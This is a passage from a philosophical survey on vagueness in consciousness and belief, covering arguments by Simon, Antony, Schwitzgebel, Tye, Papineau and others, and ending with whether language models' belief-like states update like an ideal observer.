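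What an experience represents can also be vague. Schwitzgebel points out that someone can picture a speckled hen without picturing any definite number of speckles. Simon (2017), in *Vagueness and Zombies*, adds that it can be vague whether a feeling is a pain or a tickle. In both examples there is definitely an experience. Michael Tye once offered a tone that slowly fades into silence as a case where it is vague whether there is an experience at all. As Schwitzgebel recounts in *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021), Tye now rejects the example because people can hear silence, so the listener is conscious throughout and the only doubt is about what she hears.

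Some creatures may be more conscious than others without any of them being borderline cases. Lee and Mankowitz (2026), in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, argue that "conscious" sometimes works as a minimal-standard adjective. "Wet" is a familiar adjective of this kind. One towel can be wetter than another, but a little water is enough to make a towel wet. Simon likewise accepts that consciousness can be more or less intense, and denies only that it can be more or less true that someone is conscious. (Minimal-standard adjectives can still be vague, since a single molecule of water does not make a towel wet.)

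Surgeons may have produced real borderline cases of consciousness by performing hemispherotomies, which disconnect one half of a patient's brain from the rest. Gauvry (2026), in *Current Challenges in Modeling Minimal Phenomenal Experiences*, uses this operation to challenge Thomas Metzinger's account of the simplest possible experience. A very simple experience is still an experience, but it is unclear whether the disconnected half has any. This uncertainty could be ordinary ignorance rather than a sign of a borderline case, because the disconnected half cannot report whether it feels anything.

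### The light and the switch

Simon compares asking whether someone is conscious to asking whether a light is on. The light may be bright or dim, but if it gives any light at all, it is on. Many people who study consciousness think of it this way. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) says that existing criteria leave infants and some patients with brain damage in a grey zone, but that "it either feels like something to be that system or it does not".

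In *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?*, Michael Antony (2008) tried to turn this intuition into an argument. He sets out four conditions for conceiving of borderline cases of anything, and argues that we cannot meet all of them for conscious states. As Schwitzgebel explains the argument, people who understand a vague concept can imagine a series of cases in which some feature gradually changes. For baldness, they imagine men with less and less hair. Antony asks which feature could change in this way for consciousness. It can't be something like having a point of view, because anything with a point of view is already conscious. It can't be the number of neurons or how they are organised either, because our concept of consciousness doesn't imply that these matter. People who think the mind is not physical have the same concept.

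Simon agrees with Antony's conclusion but not with his argument. He thinks Antony's conditions, as stated, are too weak because almost any concept meets them. Antony may mean that the changing feature must explain why a case is borderline, but Simon replies that this needs a defence, and cites Berit Brogaard's argument that even "bald" would then fail the test. It might also be part of our concept of consciousness that conscious beings are complex, even if complexity does not guarantee consciousness. Complexity could then be the feature that changes across cases of consciousness, as the amount of hair does across cases of baldness.

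### Simon's argument from zombies

Simon's own argument is about single cases. It uses the idea of a *zombie*, an exact physical copy of a person that has no experiences. In outline, it runs:

1. For every borderline case of a word, there is a true description that would show any sufficiently competent speaker why the case is borderline.
2. Zombies are conceivable. In other words, nobody could work out from the physical facts alone that anything is conscious.
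3. Knowing exactly how people ought to use their words would not help anyone to work this out.
4. If a physical description showed competent speakers why a creature was a borderline case of consciousness, they could work out from it that the creature was not definitely a zombie.
5. So no purely physical description shows this.
6. No other description shows it either.
7. Therefore nothing is a borderline case of consciousness.

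Simon calls line 1 the Positive Characterization Thesis. Suppose Al is a borderline case of "tall" in a room of European men of ordinary size. Describing him as "5 foot 10" explains why he is a borderline case, whereas describing him as "borderline tall" only restates that he is one.

"Physical" here covers descriptions of what a creature's parts do as well as what they are made of. Line 5 therefore excludes most of the examples philosophers have suggested, such as a brain whose neurons are moving further apart or a signal that only just reaches enough of the brain, since a zombie could fit any of these descriptions.

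Simon has no general proof of line 6 and defends it by ruling out alternatives. We could describe a creature that definitely feels either pain or nothing, with no fact about which, but we would then have to explain what makes it a borderline case of pain. We could also describe a woman falling asleep, but her experience may stop at an exact moment that we don't know.

Many *physicalists*, who hold that everything is physical, accept that zombies are conceivable but say they are impossible. This is a common reply to other zombie arguments, but it does not help against Simon's, which requires only that zombies are conceivable. A physicalist who wants to reject line 2 has to say that we cannot coherently imagine a zombie.

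Simon allows one exception to line 6. According to *Russellian monism*, physics describes only the structure and behavior of matter, while consciousness depends on what matter is like in itself. If this is right, concepts we do not yet have might supply the missing description.

Schwitzgebel does not challenge line 2, but he objects to Simon's inference that what we cannot describe does not exist. In 1500, people might have thought that gold shaded into lead and that a sharp line separated living from lifeless things. They would have been wrong about both, but they could still have used their words to talk about gold and living things. Our concept of consciousness might be equally imperfect. Schwitzgebel adds that if he had the right theory of consciousness, he could use it to describe a borderline case.

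Simon would answer that a scientific theory cannot supply the kind of description he asks for. Suppose scientists found that consciousness was the same thing as brain activity at roughly 40 cycles per second. "Roughly" is vague, so some brain activity would be a borderline case of consciousness. The discovery would explain why, but Simon wants an explanation that comes from how competent speakers use "conscious". It is hard to see why every borderline case must have an explanation of this kind. After such a discovery, it would be more natural to give up line 1 than to deny that the case was borderline.

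### Graded brains

Schwitzgebel considers four options: nothing is conscious, everything is, consciousness has a sharp boundary, or it has borderline cases. Few people accept the first two, so to show that there are borderline cases, he mainly has to argue against a sharp boundary.

He points out that most scientific theories tie consciousness to something that comes in degrees. According to global workspace theories, for example, a state is conscious if its information is available to systems throughout the brain, such as those for speech, memory and planning. It can be available to more or fewer of these systems, and for a longer or shorter time. Other theories require flexible learning or the ability to represent one's own mind, which also come in degrees. On each of these theories, a creature is conscious if it has *enough* of something, and nothing in the theory suggests that there is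 an exact threshold for "enough".

Someone might still compare the start of consciousness to water freezing, but freezing takes time, as gradualists about belief can also point out, and Schwitzgebel notes that many of water's properties change together when it freezes. If consciousness began like this, we would expect other large changes at the same moment. People change in many ways when they wake up, but waking is not the boundary of consciousness, because people also have experiences in dreams. Under anaesthesia, different brain networks change at different times. A defender of the sharp boundary could say that consciousness sometimes begins without any other large change, but then consciousness would seem to make very little difference to what a creature does or thinks.

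Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez offered a mathematical model of sudden loss in 2024. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, describes and criticises it. Let H be how vivid a person's experience is, and let L be a number that depends on how many neurons are active. Vividness changes over time according to the equation

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵.

H stops changing when the right-hand side is zero. If L is between −0.25 and 0, a vivid experience settles at H = √((1 + √(1 + 4L))/2). If L is below −0.25, there is no such level, and H falls to zero.

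| L | Level at which a vivid experience settles |
|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.94 |
| −0.20 | 0.85 |
| −0.24 | 0.77 |
| −0.26 | 0 |

A tiny drop in L just above −0.25 makes little difference, but a tiny drop past that point ends the experience. Mogensen objects that nobody has given a reason to think vividness obeys this equation. He adds that H still passes through every value on its way to zero, and the model leaves open whether it falls quickly. While H falls, the person's experience gets dimmer, so in the model experience fades, and the only sharp boundary is where H reaches zero.

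Schwitzgebel describes what he calls the Luminous Penny View, on which consciousness begins with the smallest possible amount, just as a person with one penny has some money. The view explains why nobody notices a dramatic change at the boundary. Schwitzgebel asks which animal has only a penny's worth. A lizard has complex vision, so if it sees anything consciously, it presumably sees more than a grey dot. The senses of ants and snails also seem too rich for a penny's worth. If we keep looking for something simple enough, we may end up attributing consciousness to thermostats or particles, which is close to saying that everything is conscious.

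These arguments make a sharp boundary look unlikely if consciousness depends on the brain in the way scientific theories suggest, but they do not identify any borderline cases. One of Schwitzgebel's candidates comes from experiments in which an image appears briefly before another image masks it. Most people consciously see an image that lasts 200 milliseconds, but normally not one that lasts 30. In between, they are often unsure whether there was anything to see. Some of these cases may be borderline experiences, but people might also be unsure about experiences they definitely had. Schwitzgebel does not commit himself to any particular example.

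### Trying to imagine a borderline experience

Even people who accept the argument from graded brains may feel they can't make sense of its conclusion. If we try to imagine being a borderline conscious snail, we imagine either a faint experience or nothing.

Schwitzgebel also finds this intuitive, but thinks the intuition comes from an impossible demand. We want to know what a borderline experience would be like, although by definition there is nothing that it is determinately like. Someone who looks through a filter that shows only clearly bald people will never see a borderline case, but should not conclude that there are none. He also imagines a schoolchild who rejects the number 3i because nobody can count 3i sheep. The child is applying the wrong test, since mathematicians use such numbers without contradiction.

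The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* adds an explanation based on Nagel's account of imagination. Nagel thought we imagine an experience from the inside by putting ourselves into a state that resembles it. If so, someone who tried to imagine a borderline experience could at best have a borderline experience of imagining it.

Geoffrey Hall raises a similar point about knowledge. According to Schwitzgebel, Hall criticizes Antony and Simon on the basis of the logic of vagueness and its relation to knowledge, and the review credits Hall with exploring how vagueness in consciousness could prevent definite knowledge of borderline cases. Suppose it is indeterminate whether a woman falling asleep is having an experience. She can know that she is having one only if she is, so it cannot be determinately true that she knows this. We should therefore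 not expect her to report a clear example. Mogensen, who cites Hall, concludes that there are few explicit arguments for a sharp boundary and that they face significant challenges.

This explains why borderline experiences would be hard to imagine if they existed, which weakens the case against them. But it gives us reason to believe in them only if we already accept that consciousness has a graded basis.

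### Papineau on what "conscious" refers to

David Papineau thinks it can be indeterminate whether something is conscious, but for a different reason. According to *No way into Moggy's mind*, a Times Higher Education review of his book *Thinking about Consciousness*, he compared this to whether he himself was bald. In a 2003 article that Schwitzgebel quotes, Papineau calls that comparison "less than perfect", because baldness is a matter of degree. He says the problem with "conscious" is that nothing settles which kind of property it refers to.

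His new comparison is with a traditional Inuit word for whale oil. Suppose that traders introduced a petroleum product that looked and worked just like whale oil. The word would apply to the new product if it referred to anything with the right look and use, but not if it referred to a biological or chemical substance. How people had used the word before probably didn't determine which of these it referred to.

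A silicon copy of a man could have parts that do the same jobs as the parts of his brain. When people call themselves conscious, they might be referring to a biological property that the copy lacks or to a pattern of organisation that it shares. If nothing settles which they are referring to, it is indeterminate whether the copy is conscious, even though it is not halfway along any scale. Papineau thinks this makes the prospects for a science of consciousness poor, because no experiment could settle such a case.

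Schwitzgebel disagrees with Papineau. He thinks that our experiences share one obvious property, that "conscious" refers to it, and that only its boundaries are vague. But if Papineau is right that there are several candidates for what "conscious" refers to, each of them probably has vague boundaries too. Chin's *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness* (2015) defends a view close to Papineau's, while Antony's *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006) concludes that Papineau's argument fails.

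Simon's conclusion is compatible with a version of Papineau's view, because Simon argues only that "conscious" is not *vague* and allows that it might be indeterminate in some way that competent speakers could not detect. Both also start from the fact that our use of the word "conscious" has few connections with physical descriptions. Simon infers that no physical description could show us a borderline case, while Papineau infers that our usage cannot determine which physical property the word refers to.

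### A borderline experience that is not dim

Mogensen uses borderline consciousness to answer an argument by David Chalmers. Chalmers imagines Dave, who is watching a loud and colourful basketball game. Someone replaces Dave's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do the same jobs, until nothing biological remains. The result, Robot, behaves exactly as Dave would. If Robot is not conscious, Dave's experience must either stop suddenly or fade. Chalmers thinks a sudden stop at one particular neuron would be arbitrary and unlike anything else in nature. But if the experience faded, someone halfway along the series, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would see pale pink shirts and sincerely report bright red ones. Chalmers finds it very implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about his own experience, so he concludes that Robot is conscious.

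Mogensen offers a third possibility, in which it is indeterminate whether Joe has the same vivid experience as Dave, but determinate that he has no other. Joe never has the faded experience of seeing pale pink, so he is never definitely wrong about what he sees.

This answer depends on two controversial assumptions. One is that consciousness is essentially a kind of brain activity and can be vague, just as it is vague how much silicon a brain can contain. The other is that Dave's whole experience depends on a single pattern of activity across his brain. Otherwise, replacing only his visual neurons could take away his sight while he still insisted he could see.

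Mogensen compares the series of neuron replacements to a sentence about bright yellow socks that someone rewrites repeatedly, each time more faintly. The socks it describes stay bright yellow however faint the writing becomes. He uses this to reassure epistemicists, who have to accept that replacing one particular neuron would end the experience. If the brain activity that carries an experience can weaken without dimming what it represents, the sudden disappearance of a vivid experience is less mysterious.

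Mogensen shows that borderline consciousness need not be faint or confused, but he assumes that consciousness can be vague. Someone with the intuition that consciousness is either on or off, like a light, can still object that Mogensen has described a borderline brain and merely assumed that the experience is borderline too.

### Tye's precise ingredient

Tye used to think consciousness was vague. In his 2021 book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, he presents a paradox. If consciousness is physical, it must be vague, since the physical states that could explain it are vague. But we cannot conceive of a borderline case, which suggests that consciousness is sharp.

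Tye's solution is to divide consciousness into two elements. One, which he calls consciousness\*, is always either present or absent. The most basic particles have it, so quarks are conscious\* but not conscious. The other is representation, which can be vague. A person has an experience when consciousness\* passes from her particles to a state that represents something and is ready to guide what she thinks and does. Rocks have no such states, so they have no experiences. Tye compares this to a play, which may or may not be elegant even if each of its acts is.

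It is less clear whether Tye's theory allows for borderline consciousness. In the book, he writes that there can be borderline states of consciousness and traces them to the vagueness of representation. In a comment under Schwitzgebel's post, he explained that these states are borderline with respect to *what* someone experiences. They would then be like the picture of the speckled hen, and it would still be determinate whether the person was having any experience.

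The Notre Dame review raises a more serious objection. Tye admits that it can be vague whether a state is ready to guide thought and action. But if consciousness\* either passes to such a state or does not, there must be an exact point at which it does, and any such point seems arbitrary, which is the same complaint Tye makes about physicalist theories.

P. D. Magnus raised another problem under the same post. Suppose that some particles from deep space lack consciousness\*, and that they gradually replace the electrons in someone's body. One or two replacements would surely not end his consciousness, but it is unclear whether a thousand would, or replacing them all. This is a new sorites argument about consciousness\*, which was meant to be precise. Schwitzgebel suggests that Tye could say that one conscious\* particle is enough for consciousness, but considers this inelegant.

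According to the review, Tye should have questioned his assumption that consciousness has no borderline cases. In the nineteenth century, many people would have denied that there could be borderline cases of life, because they thought living things contained a vital force. Biologists no longer believe in this force and are willing to call viruses borderline cases. Tye rejects the comparison because he thinks a similar change in our concept of consciousness would imply that there had never been any experiences, which is absurd. The review's reply is that we could keep believing in experiences and give up only the idea that they involve something non-physical.

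### If consciousness is sharp

Antony (2006) argues in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* that if our concept of a conscious state is sharp, and conscious states do have a sharp boundary, then common versions of the leading theories of consciousness are false. These theories include the identity theory, on which being conscious is being in a certain kind of brain state, and functionalism, on which it is having parts that do certain jobs. The common versions explain consciousness in vague terms, and a vague description cannot exactly match a property with a sharp boundary.

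A physicalist can respond that our concept of consciousness is sharp but mistaken, as the old concept of life may have been. Epistemicists can say that even the vague terms in these theories have exact boundaries, which might coincide with the boundary of consciousness. Simon makes the milder claim that none of the leading theories could be more than approximately correct. But physicalists would still have to explain why one exact physical property is consciousness when countless others are almost the same.

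*Property dualists* hold that consciousness is not physical and that special laws of nature connect it to the brain. Perkins argues in a dissertation that strong forms of dualism cannot allow for borderline consciousness, and *Orthodox property dualism+the linguistic theory of vagueness=panpsychism* (Goff 2014) explains why this is a problem. Goff assumes that vagueness comes from language. As Schwitzgebel summarises the argument, dualists of this kind think that we know what consciousness really is just by having it. If so, we should be able to discover every way of making the word "conscious" exact just by thinking about it. Goff infers that it can never be vague whether something is conscious.

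If some large objects are conscious and others are not, the laws that connect consciousness to matter must be perfectly precise. In some cases, a slight change to a single particle would decide whether a creature was conscious. Goff finds this deeply implausible and accepts panpsychism instead.

Schwitzgebel questions whether we know our own consciousness so well. Someone can know that gold is the element with 79 protons without knowing what to say about an atom whose protons are coming apart. He also doubts that panpsychism avoids the problem. If every electron is conscious, we can ask whether every pair of electrons, or every scattered collection of particles in the universe, is a further conscious thing. If so, each particle in a person's body is part of an unimaginable number of conscious things. Most panpsychists will want to say that only some collections are conscious, and they must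 then decide whether the line between those and the rest is sharp.

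## Whether belief inherits a sharp boundary from consciousness

Suppose that consciousness has a sharp boundary, as Simon and Antony think, and that only conscious creatures have beliefs. Whether having beliefs then has a sharp boundary too depends on how belief is connected with consciousness.

*Phenomenal intentionality theory* is the most developed account of a close connection between belief and consciousness. Philosophers use "intentionality" for the aboutness of mental states. A thought that snow is white is about snow, and a woman's experience of seeing a red cube represents a red cube. On this theory, all aboutness either is, or derives from, the aboutness of conscious experience. The woman would represent a red cube just by having that kind of experience, even if no cube had ever affected her.

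One argument for the theory is that nothing in a person's brain, behaviour or surroundings seems to settle whether she is thinking about rabbits or about undetached parts of rabbits, since wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts. Supporters say that thinking about rabbits feels different from thinking about their parts, and that this difference settles what the thought is about. In *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?*, Pautz objects that they have not ruled out the many proposed physical explanations. He also thinks that if experience is needed, ordinary sensory experience may be enough.

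### Three versions of the theory

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016, revised May 2026) distinguishes a strong, a moderate and a weak version. They differ over *standing beliefs*, which people have even when they are not thinking about them.

| Version | Claim | Your belief that Paris is in France, while you sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | All aboutness is the aboutness of experiences themselves. | It is not about Paris. You are only disposed to have conscious thoughts that are. |
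| Moderate | All aboutness belongs to experiences or derives at least partly from them. | On most accounts it is about Paris, because of some connection with experiences. |
| Weak | Some aboutness belongs to experiences themselves. | It may be about Paris for reasons that have nothing to do with experience. |

Most supporters hold the moderate version. According to the encyclopedia, nobody is known to claim that a standing belief is itself an experience. Galen Strawson denies that standing beliefs are about anything. He writes, "To have a belief is not to be in any contentful mental state," and thinks it is to be disposed to be in one. His dispute with the moderates may be partly verbal. Most of them agree that if you have a standing belief about Paris, you are disposed to have conscious thoughts about Paris, and they disagree with him only about whether the disposition is itself about Paris.

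### The inheritance argument

The argument that belief inherits a sharp boundary runs:

1. Consciousness has no borderline cases.
2. A creature has beliefs only if it is conscious.
3. Therefore, having beliefs has no borderline cases.

The argument is strongest if "conscious" in line 2 means "having had at least one experience". If it is never vague whether a creature is having an experience, it should not be vague whether it has ever had one. "Conscious" cannot mean "having an experience now", because then nobody in a dreamless sleep would believe anything. It could mean "able to have experiences", but ability can be vague even if experience is not. For example, one patient in a coma might wake without help, and another only with a drug that nobody has invented yet.

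The argument is still invalid. Nobody is a frequent flyer without having flown at least once, and there is a sharp difference between one flight and none. But it is vague how many flights make someone a frequent flyer. In the same way, it could be vague which conscious creatures have beliefs.

In the series of 1,000 creatures, the last believer could be any creature from 582 to 642. The effect of a sharp boundary for consciousness depends on where that boundary falls.

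| Last conscious creature | Borderline believers |
|---|---|
| 700 | Creatures 583 to 642 |
| 620 | Creatures 583 to 620 |
| 582 | None |

If creature 700 is the last conscious one, the boundary of consciousness makes no difference to belief. If it is creature 620, there is a sharp line between the borderline believers and the creatures that clearly have no beliefs, but no sharp line between the clear believers and the borderline ones. If it is creature 582, the conclusion of the inheritance argument is true, but only because the boundary happens to be there.

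### A premise that would make it valid

The argument becomes valid if we replace line 2 with the stronger claim that, *determinately*, a creature has beliefs if and only if it is conscious. In *Vagueness and the Philosophy of Perception*, Perkins proves the required principle, that if D(p ↔ q), where D means "determinately", then p is borderline if and only if q is.

For belief, the reasoning is short. By line 1, every creature is either determinately conscious or determinately not. If it is determinately conscious, and it is determinate that all conscious creatures have beliefs, then it determinately has beliefs. If it is determinately not conscious, and it is determinate that only conscious creatures have beliefs, then it determinately has none. (This assumes that whatever follows from determinate truths is also determinate.)

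However, the new premise implies that every conscious creature has beliefs, which phenomenal intentionality theory does not imply. A simple animal might feel warmth and nothing else. Its experience might even represent warmth without the animal believing anything.

A more plausible premise would link belief to a particular kind of experience. It would say that it is determinate that a creature has beliefs if and only if it has had an experience of that kind, and that it is never vague whether an experience is of that kind. The second claim does not follow from the sharpness of consciousness. As Simon allows, it can be vague whether a feeling is a pain or a tickle, even when there is definitely a feeling.

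### If belief is conscious thought

The best candidate for the right kind of experience is conscious thought. Terence Horgan and John Tienson hold that believing something feels different from wondering about it or hoping for it, and that thoughts with different contents also feel different. In one of their examples, someone hears "Visiting relatives can be boring" first as a remark about guests and then as a remark about going to see family. The sound may be the same, but Horgan and Tienson find that the whole experience changes. If believing something is just having an experience of accepting it, a baby's first belief might arrive at an exact moment.

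Introspection has not settled whether these experiences exist. Some people who look for them don't find them. Robert Wilson tried thinking that George Bush was president, and noticed images and sounds from a speech. He wandered around the room, had the same thought again, and noticed nothing like that. Other critics accept that the two readings of Horgan and Tienson's sentence feel different, but attribute the difference to imagery or emotion.

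Even if there is a special experience of accepting something, it could be vague which experiences count. Perkins thinks something similar about consciousness in general, that it is never vague whether a creature has a precisely specified property, but it can be vague whether that property is a conscious one. In the same way, a baby who watches her father hide a toy might definitely have an experience with an exact character, even though it is vague whether that experience is acceptance or only a feeling of expectation.

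The claim that a thought's feel fixes its content applies, as Pautz points out, only to beliefs that are currently in mind. If those are the only beliefs, a woman in a dreamless sleep has none. Strawson thinks that having a belief is being disposed to have conscious thoughts. On that view she keeps her beliefs, but a sharp boundary for conscious thoughts is not a boundary for beliefs. So even philosophers who accept the strong version need a further argument to show that belief begins sharply.

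### If belief derives from experience

On the moderate version, beliefs can get their content from experience in several ways. John Searle proposes that an unconscious belief is a disposition to have conscious states. He argues that we always represent a thing in some particular way, and that only consciousness can determine which way. For example, someone may think of a man as Clark Kent without thinking of him as Superman.

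Dispositions can be weak or strong. If you would think that Paris is in France as soon as someone asked, you clearly have the disposition. It is less clear that Schwitzgebel still had the relevant disposition in the case of the half-forgotten name. A baby might have a conscious thought about a hidden toy only when she is rested and the room is quiet. Even if each conscious thought had an exact beginning, it would still be vague how readily she must have such thoughts to count as having a standing belief.

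Christopher Peacocke discusses an objection which suggests that conscious thoughts are not enough to settle what someone believes. A man may say that he is not sexist, and consciously think so, but behave in plainly sexist ways. It is natural to say that he has unconscious sexist beliefs. If his behaviour matters as well as his conscious thoughts, then a case can be borderline in more ways.

Brian Loar connects consciousness and thought differently. He imagines an isolated brain that is an exact physical copy of his own. He thinks its states would seem to be directed at things just as his are, although it has never had contact with those things, and this suggests to him that experience has a directedness of its own. But in *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content*, he says that what a thought is depends partly on its *conceptual role*, meaning its inferential and probabilistic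 connections with perceptions, desires and other thoughts. A baby acquires such connections over months. She could be definitely conscious throughout while it was vague whether her states were connected well enough to be beliefs.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pautz holds that a creature's sensory experiences and their causal roles determine what it is rational for the creature to believe, and that this helps determine what it does believe. But a simple animal's experiences might give only slight support to any belief, or support two sets of beliefs equally well. Pautz's account could therefore leave it vague whether that animal has beliefs, even if every fact about its experiences is exact.

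Uriah Kriegel appeals to an ideal interpreter, who is perfectly rational and knows every fact about a creature except those about its derived aboutness. On his account, a state that is not an experience has a certain content if this interpreter is disposed to ascribe that content to it. This test may not give belief a sharp boundary. An interpreter who knew all these facts about a trout might answer "sort of" rather than simply ascribing a belief or declining to, and two equally rational interpreters might disagree.

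Kriegel's account raises a more basic problem for the inheritance argument, because it holds that a belief gets its content from the interpreter's experiences rather than the believer's. This allows a creature with no experiences to have beliefs, so someone can accept the moderate version and reject line 2. The weak version doesn't support line 2 either, since it allows for aboutness that has nothing to do with experience.

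All three versions are also claims only about actual mental states, so the moderate version could be true even if some merely possible creature had beliefs without consciousness. The inheritance argument needs a stronger claim to cover imaginary cases, such as Dennett's ever-improving thermostat.

### If consciousness is a kind of representation

Some philosophers reverse the order of explanation. According to *representationalism about consciousness*, experiences are representational states that meet certain further conditions. Many supporters hope to explain consciousness in this way, so they cannot also explain all representation by consciousness. But many phenomenal intentionality theorists hold that experiences are representational states without trying to reduce either to the other.

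Suppose it is determinate that a creature is having an experience if and only if it is in a state that represents something in the right way. Perkins's principle then implies that if it can be vague whether a creature is in such a state, it can be vague whether it is having an experience. Anyone who is sure that consciousness is sharp must therefore deny either that this kind of representation can be vague or that experience is determinately tied to it.

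In *Borderline Experiences One Cannot Undergo*, Sebastián (2015) uses this approach to argue against the popular combination of representationalism and a *teleological* theory of content, on which a state represents what natural selection selected it to indicate. Suppose a mutation gives one animal a brain state that occurs whenever she sees something red. The state represents nothing in her, because selection has not yet had time to act, but it represents red in her distant descendants, because it helped enough of their ancestors to survive and reproduce.

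Selection is gradual, so for some intermediate animals it is indeterminate whether the state represents red. The state responds to the same colour in every generation, so if it does not represent red in one of these animals, it represents nothing. It is therefore also indeterminate whether the state represents anything.

Sebastián calls two descriptions *interindeterminate* if something can be a borderline case of both at once. "Yellow" and "green" are interindeterminate, since some shades are borderline cases of both. "Is hairy" and "lacks hair" are not, because a man with only a little fuzz may be a borderline case of lacking hair but is definitely not hairy.

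If experiences are representational states, the animals in the middle of the series are borderline cases both of having a vivid experience of red, such as seeing a ripe tomato in sunlight, and of having no experience at all. Sebastián thinks this is impossible. For the sake of argument, he allows that hearing a very quiet sound or feeling a very weak pain could be a borderline experience. But he thinks anything close enough to a vivid experience of red to be a borderline case of it must definitely be an experience. He concludes that we should reject the combination of views.

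Functionalists can avoid this result. If someone removed a man's neurons one at a time, the role of his brain state would gradually change. His headache could weaken by degrees, as it does after a painkiller, before it became unclear whether he felt anything. The animals in Sebastián's series have no such weaker feelings in between, because the brain state plays the same role in all of them and only its history differs.

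Sebastián's argument is as strong as the intuition that a vivid experience cannot border directly on nothing. Mogensen rejects this intuition. In his example of Joe at the basketball game, it is indeterminate whether Joe has a vivid experience but determinate that he has no fainter one. Someone who finds Joe's case possible has little reason to accept Sebastián's conclusion. Others will think both cases are impossible for the same reason.

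The corresponding result for belief is much less strange. On a teleological theory of belief, it could be indeterminate whether an animal believes that a berry is red or believes nothing. A belief need not fade as it becomes less clearly a belief. Sebastián does not find the vagueness of representation particularly worrying unless representation is identified with experience.

Perkins finds another conflict between representationalism and vagueness. In one example, a woman looks at a dark red canvas. In a series of other possible situations, the canvas is slightly more orange each time, but her experience stays exactly the same. She sees the colour accurately in the first situation and inaccurately in the last. Somewhere in between, it is vague whether she sees it accurately. Perkins argues that there are no vague properties, so the vagueness must concern which range of colours her experience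 attributes to the canvas. But what the experience is like is not vague. If that is right, there cannot be a determinate match between what the experience is like and what it represents.

Perkins considers the reply that representationalism is true but not determinately true. He thinks the reply deserves more study but has a drawback, since it leaves several relations of representing that always go together for no evident reason. Someone who thinks that all and only conscious creatures have beliefs could give a similar reply. If that view is true but not determinately true, consciousness could be sharp while belief is vague.

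### Belief without the conscious part

In *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel treats feelings and conscious thoughts as only part of the pattern of dispositions that makes up a belief. He therefore thinks that something with no experiences could be "at best" a borderline or in-between believer. If he is right, the sharp condition in line 2 is not a strict condition, and there could be borderline believers on the unconscious side of a sharp boundary for consciousness. In the series of 1,000, creature 621 could be a borderline believer even if creature 620 were the last conscious one.

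Other dispositional accounts do not mention feelings. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) calls these accounts *narrow dispositionalism* and includes those of Robert Stalnaker and Ruth Barcan Marcus among them. On a narrow account, line 2 is false unless only conscious creatures can have the right dispositions.

Schwitzgebel expects people to need a word for what such accounts describe even if genuine belief requires consciousness. He proposes *belief\**, which requires the right dispositions to behave and to enter other states that we can define by behaviour, but no conscious experience. In one of his examples, a nursing assistant robot puts some pills in a drawer, and somebody moves them while it is away. At pill time the robot goes to the drawer, then asks whether anybody has moved the pills. It is useful to say that the robot believed\* the pills were in the drawer, whether or not it has ever felt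 anything.

Schwitzgebel suggests that a language model would believe\* that Paris is the capital of France if it met several conditions. It would consistently give that answer when asked, and frequently state the fact when it was relevant to something else the model was writing. It would rarely deny the fact or produce text that looked like an admission of ignorance. It would commonly draw obvious conclusions from the fact when they mattered to its answers, and these tendencies would be fairly stable unless it received new evidence. Words such as "consistently", "rarely" and "fairly stable" have no exact boundaries, and Schwitzgebel regards this as an advantage.

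The inheritance argument cannot show that belief\* is sharp, because belief\* does not require consciousness. The word also applies to people. The woman believes\* that her bus leaves at eight, the fertilised cell believes\* nothing, and the relevant behaviour changes very little from one second to the next. The sorites argument about belief can therefore be repeated for belief\*, even if her first experience came at an exact second and she could have had no genuine belief before it.

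A defender of the inheritance argument can fairly object that this changes the subject, since the argument was about belief, not belief\*. Schwitzgebel agrees that the two differ, and that people care about what others feel as well as what they do. But he predicts that people will drop the asterisk, and "belief" will come to mean what "belief\*" means now. The inheritance argument would then no longer apply to the word "belief", though people could still use another word to ask when conscious belief begins.

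## One scale of believing or many

A system could meet one condition for belief\*, such as answering consistently, and fail another, such as drawing obvious conclusions. If genuine belief also depends on several abilities, two systems may both be borderline believers with neither closer than the other to having beliefs.

"Tall" has one underlying scale, height, while "healthy" has several, including the condition of a person's heart, the condition of her muscles and joints, and her freedom from disease. D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, call an adjective *multidimensional* if whether it applies depends on several such factors. Hedden and Nebel, in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, give the example of "democratic", which depends on elections, turnout, civil liberties and the independence of the courts. D'Ambrosio and Hedden discuss only adjectives,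 but they think verbs can arguably be multidimensional too, and "believe" may be one such verb.

A word can have several dimensions without having several meanings. The linguist Christopher Kennedy suggested that "large", said of a city, can refer to either its population or its sprawl. D'Ambrosio and Hedden reply that people can also use the word to take both into account at once. Likewise, someone who asks whether a trout has beliefs may have more than one of its abilities in mind.

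### Abilities that can come apart

People expect a believer to be right about many ordinary things, to be fairly consistent, to act on what it takes to be true, to change its mind when the evidence changes, and otherwise to keep its opinions. A believer can have some of these abilities without the rest. Someone who thinks that lizards run every government may be very consistent but usually wrong. A quiz champion may know thousands of facts but fail to notice that some of his other opinions contradict them.

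Curry (2023), in *Morgan’s Quaker gun and the species of belief*, describes piping plovers, birds that lure predators away from their nests by pretending to have a broken wing. They do this whenever a predator comes close to the nest, even if there are no eggs or chicks to protect. The behaviour looks like a clever plan to save the chicks, and it usually suits the situation, but it doesn't depend on whether there is anything in the nest to save.

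Two believers can also agree now but respond very differently to new evidence. Suppose an observer starts with no idea how biased a coin is and sees k heads in n tosses. She should expect heads on the next toss with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). This is 0.5 both after one head in two tosses and after 20 heads in 40. If the next toss comes up heads, the probability rises to 0.6 in the first case but only to about 0.51 in the second.

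In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined whether language models, programs trained to predict text, reflect this difference. They gave nine models the results of 64 tosses, either as a full list or as totals, and measured how many new tosses would carry the same weight as the old evidence in each model. For an ideal observer, the number is 64 in both cases. For the models, it ranged from 20 to 53 with the list and from 9 to 151 with the totals. A model's current estimate therefore poorly predicted how it would revise that estimate.

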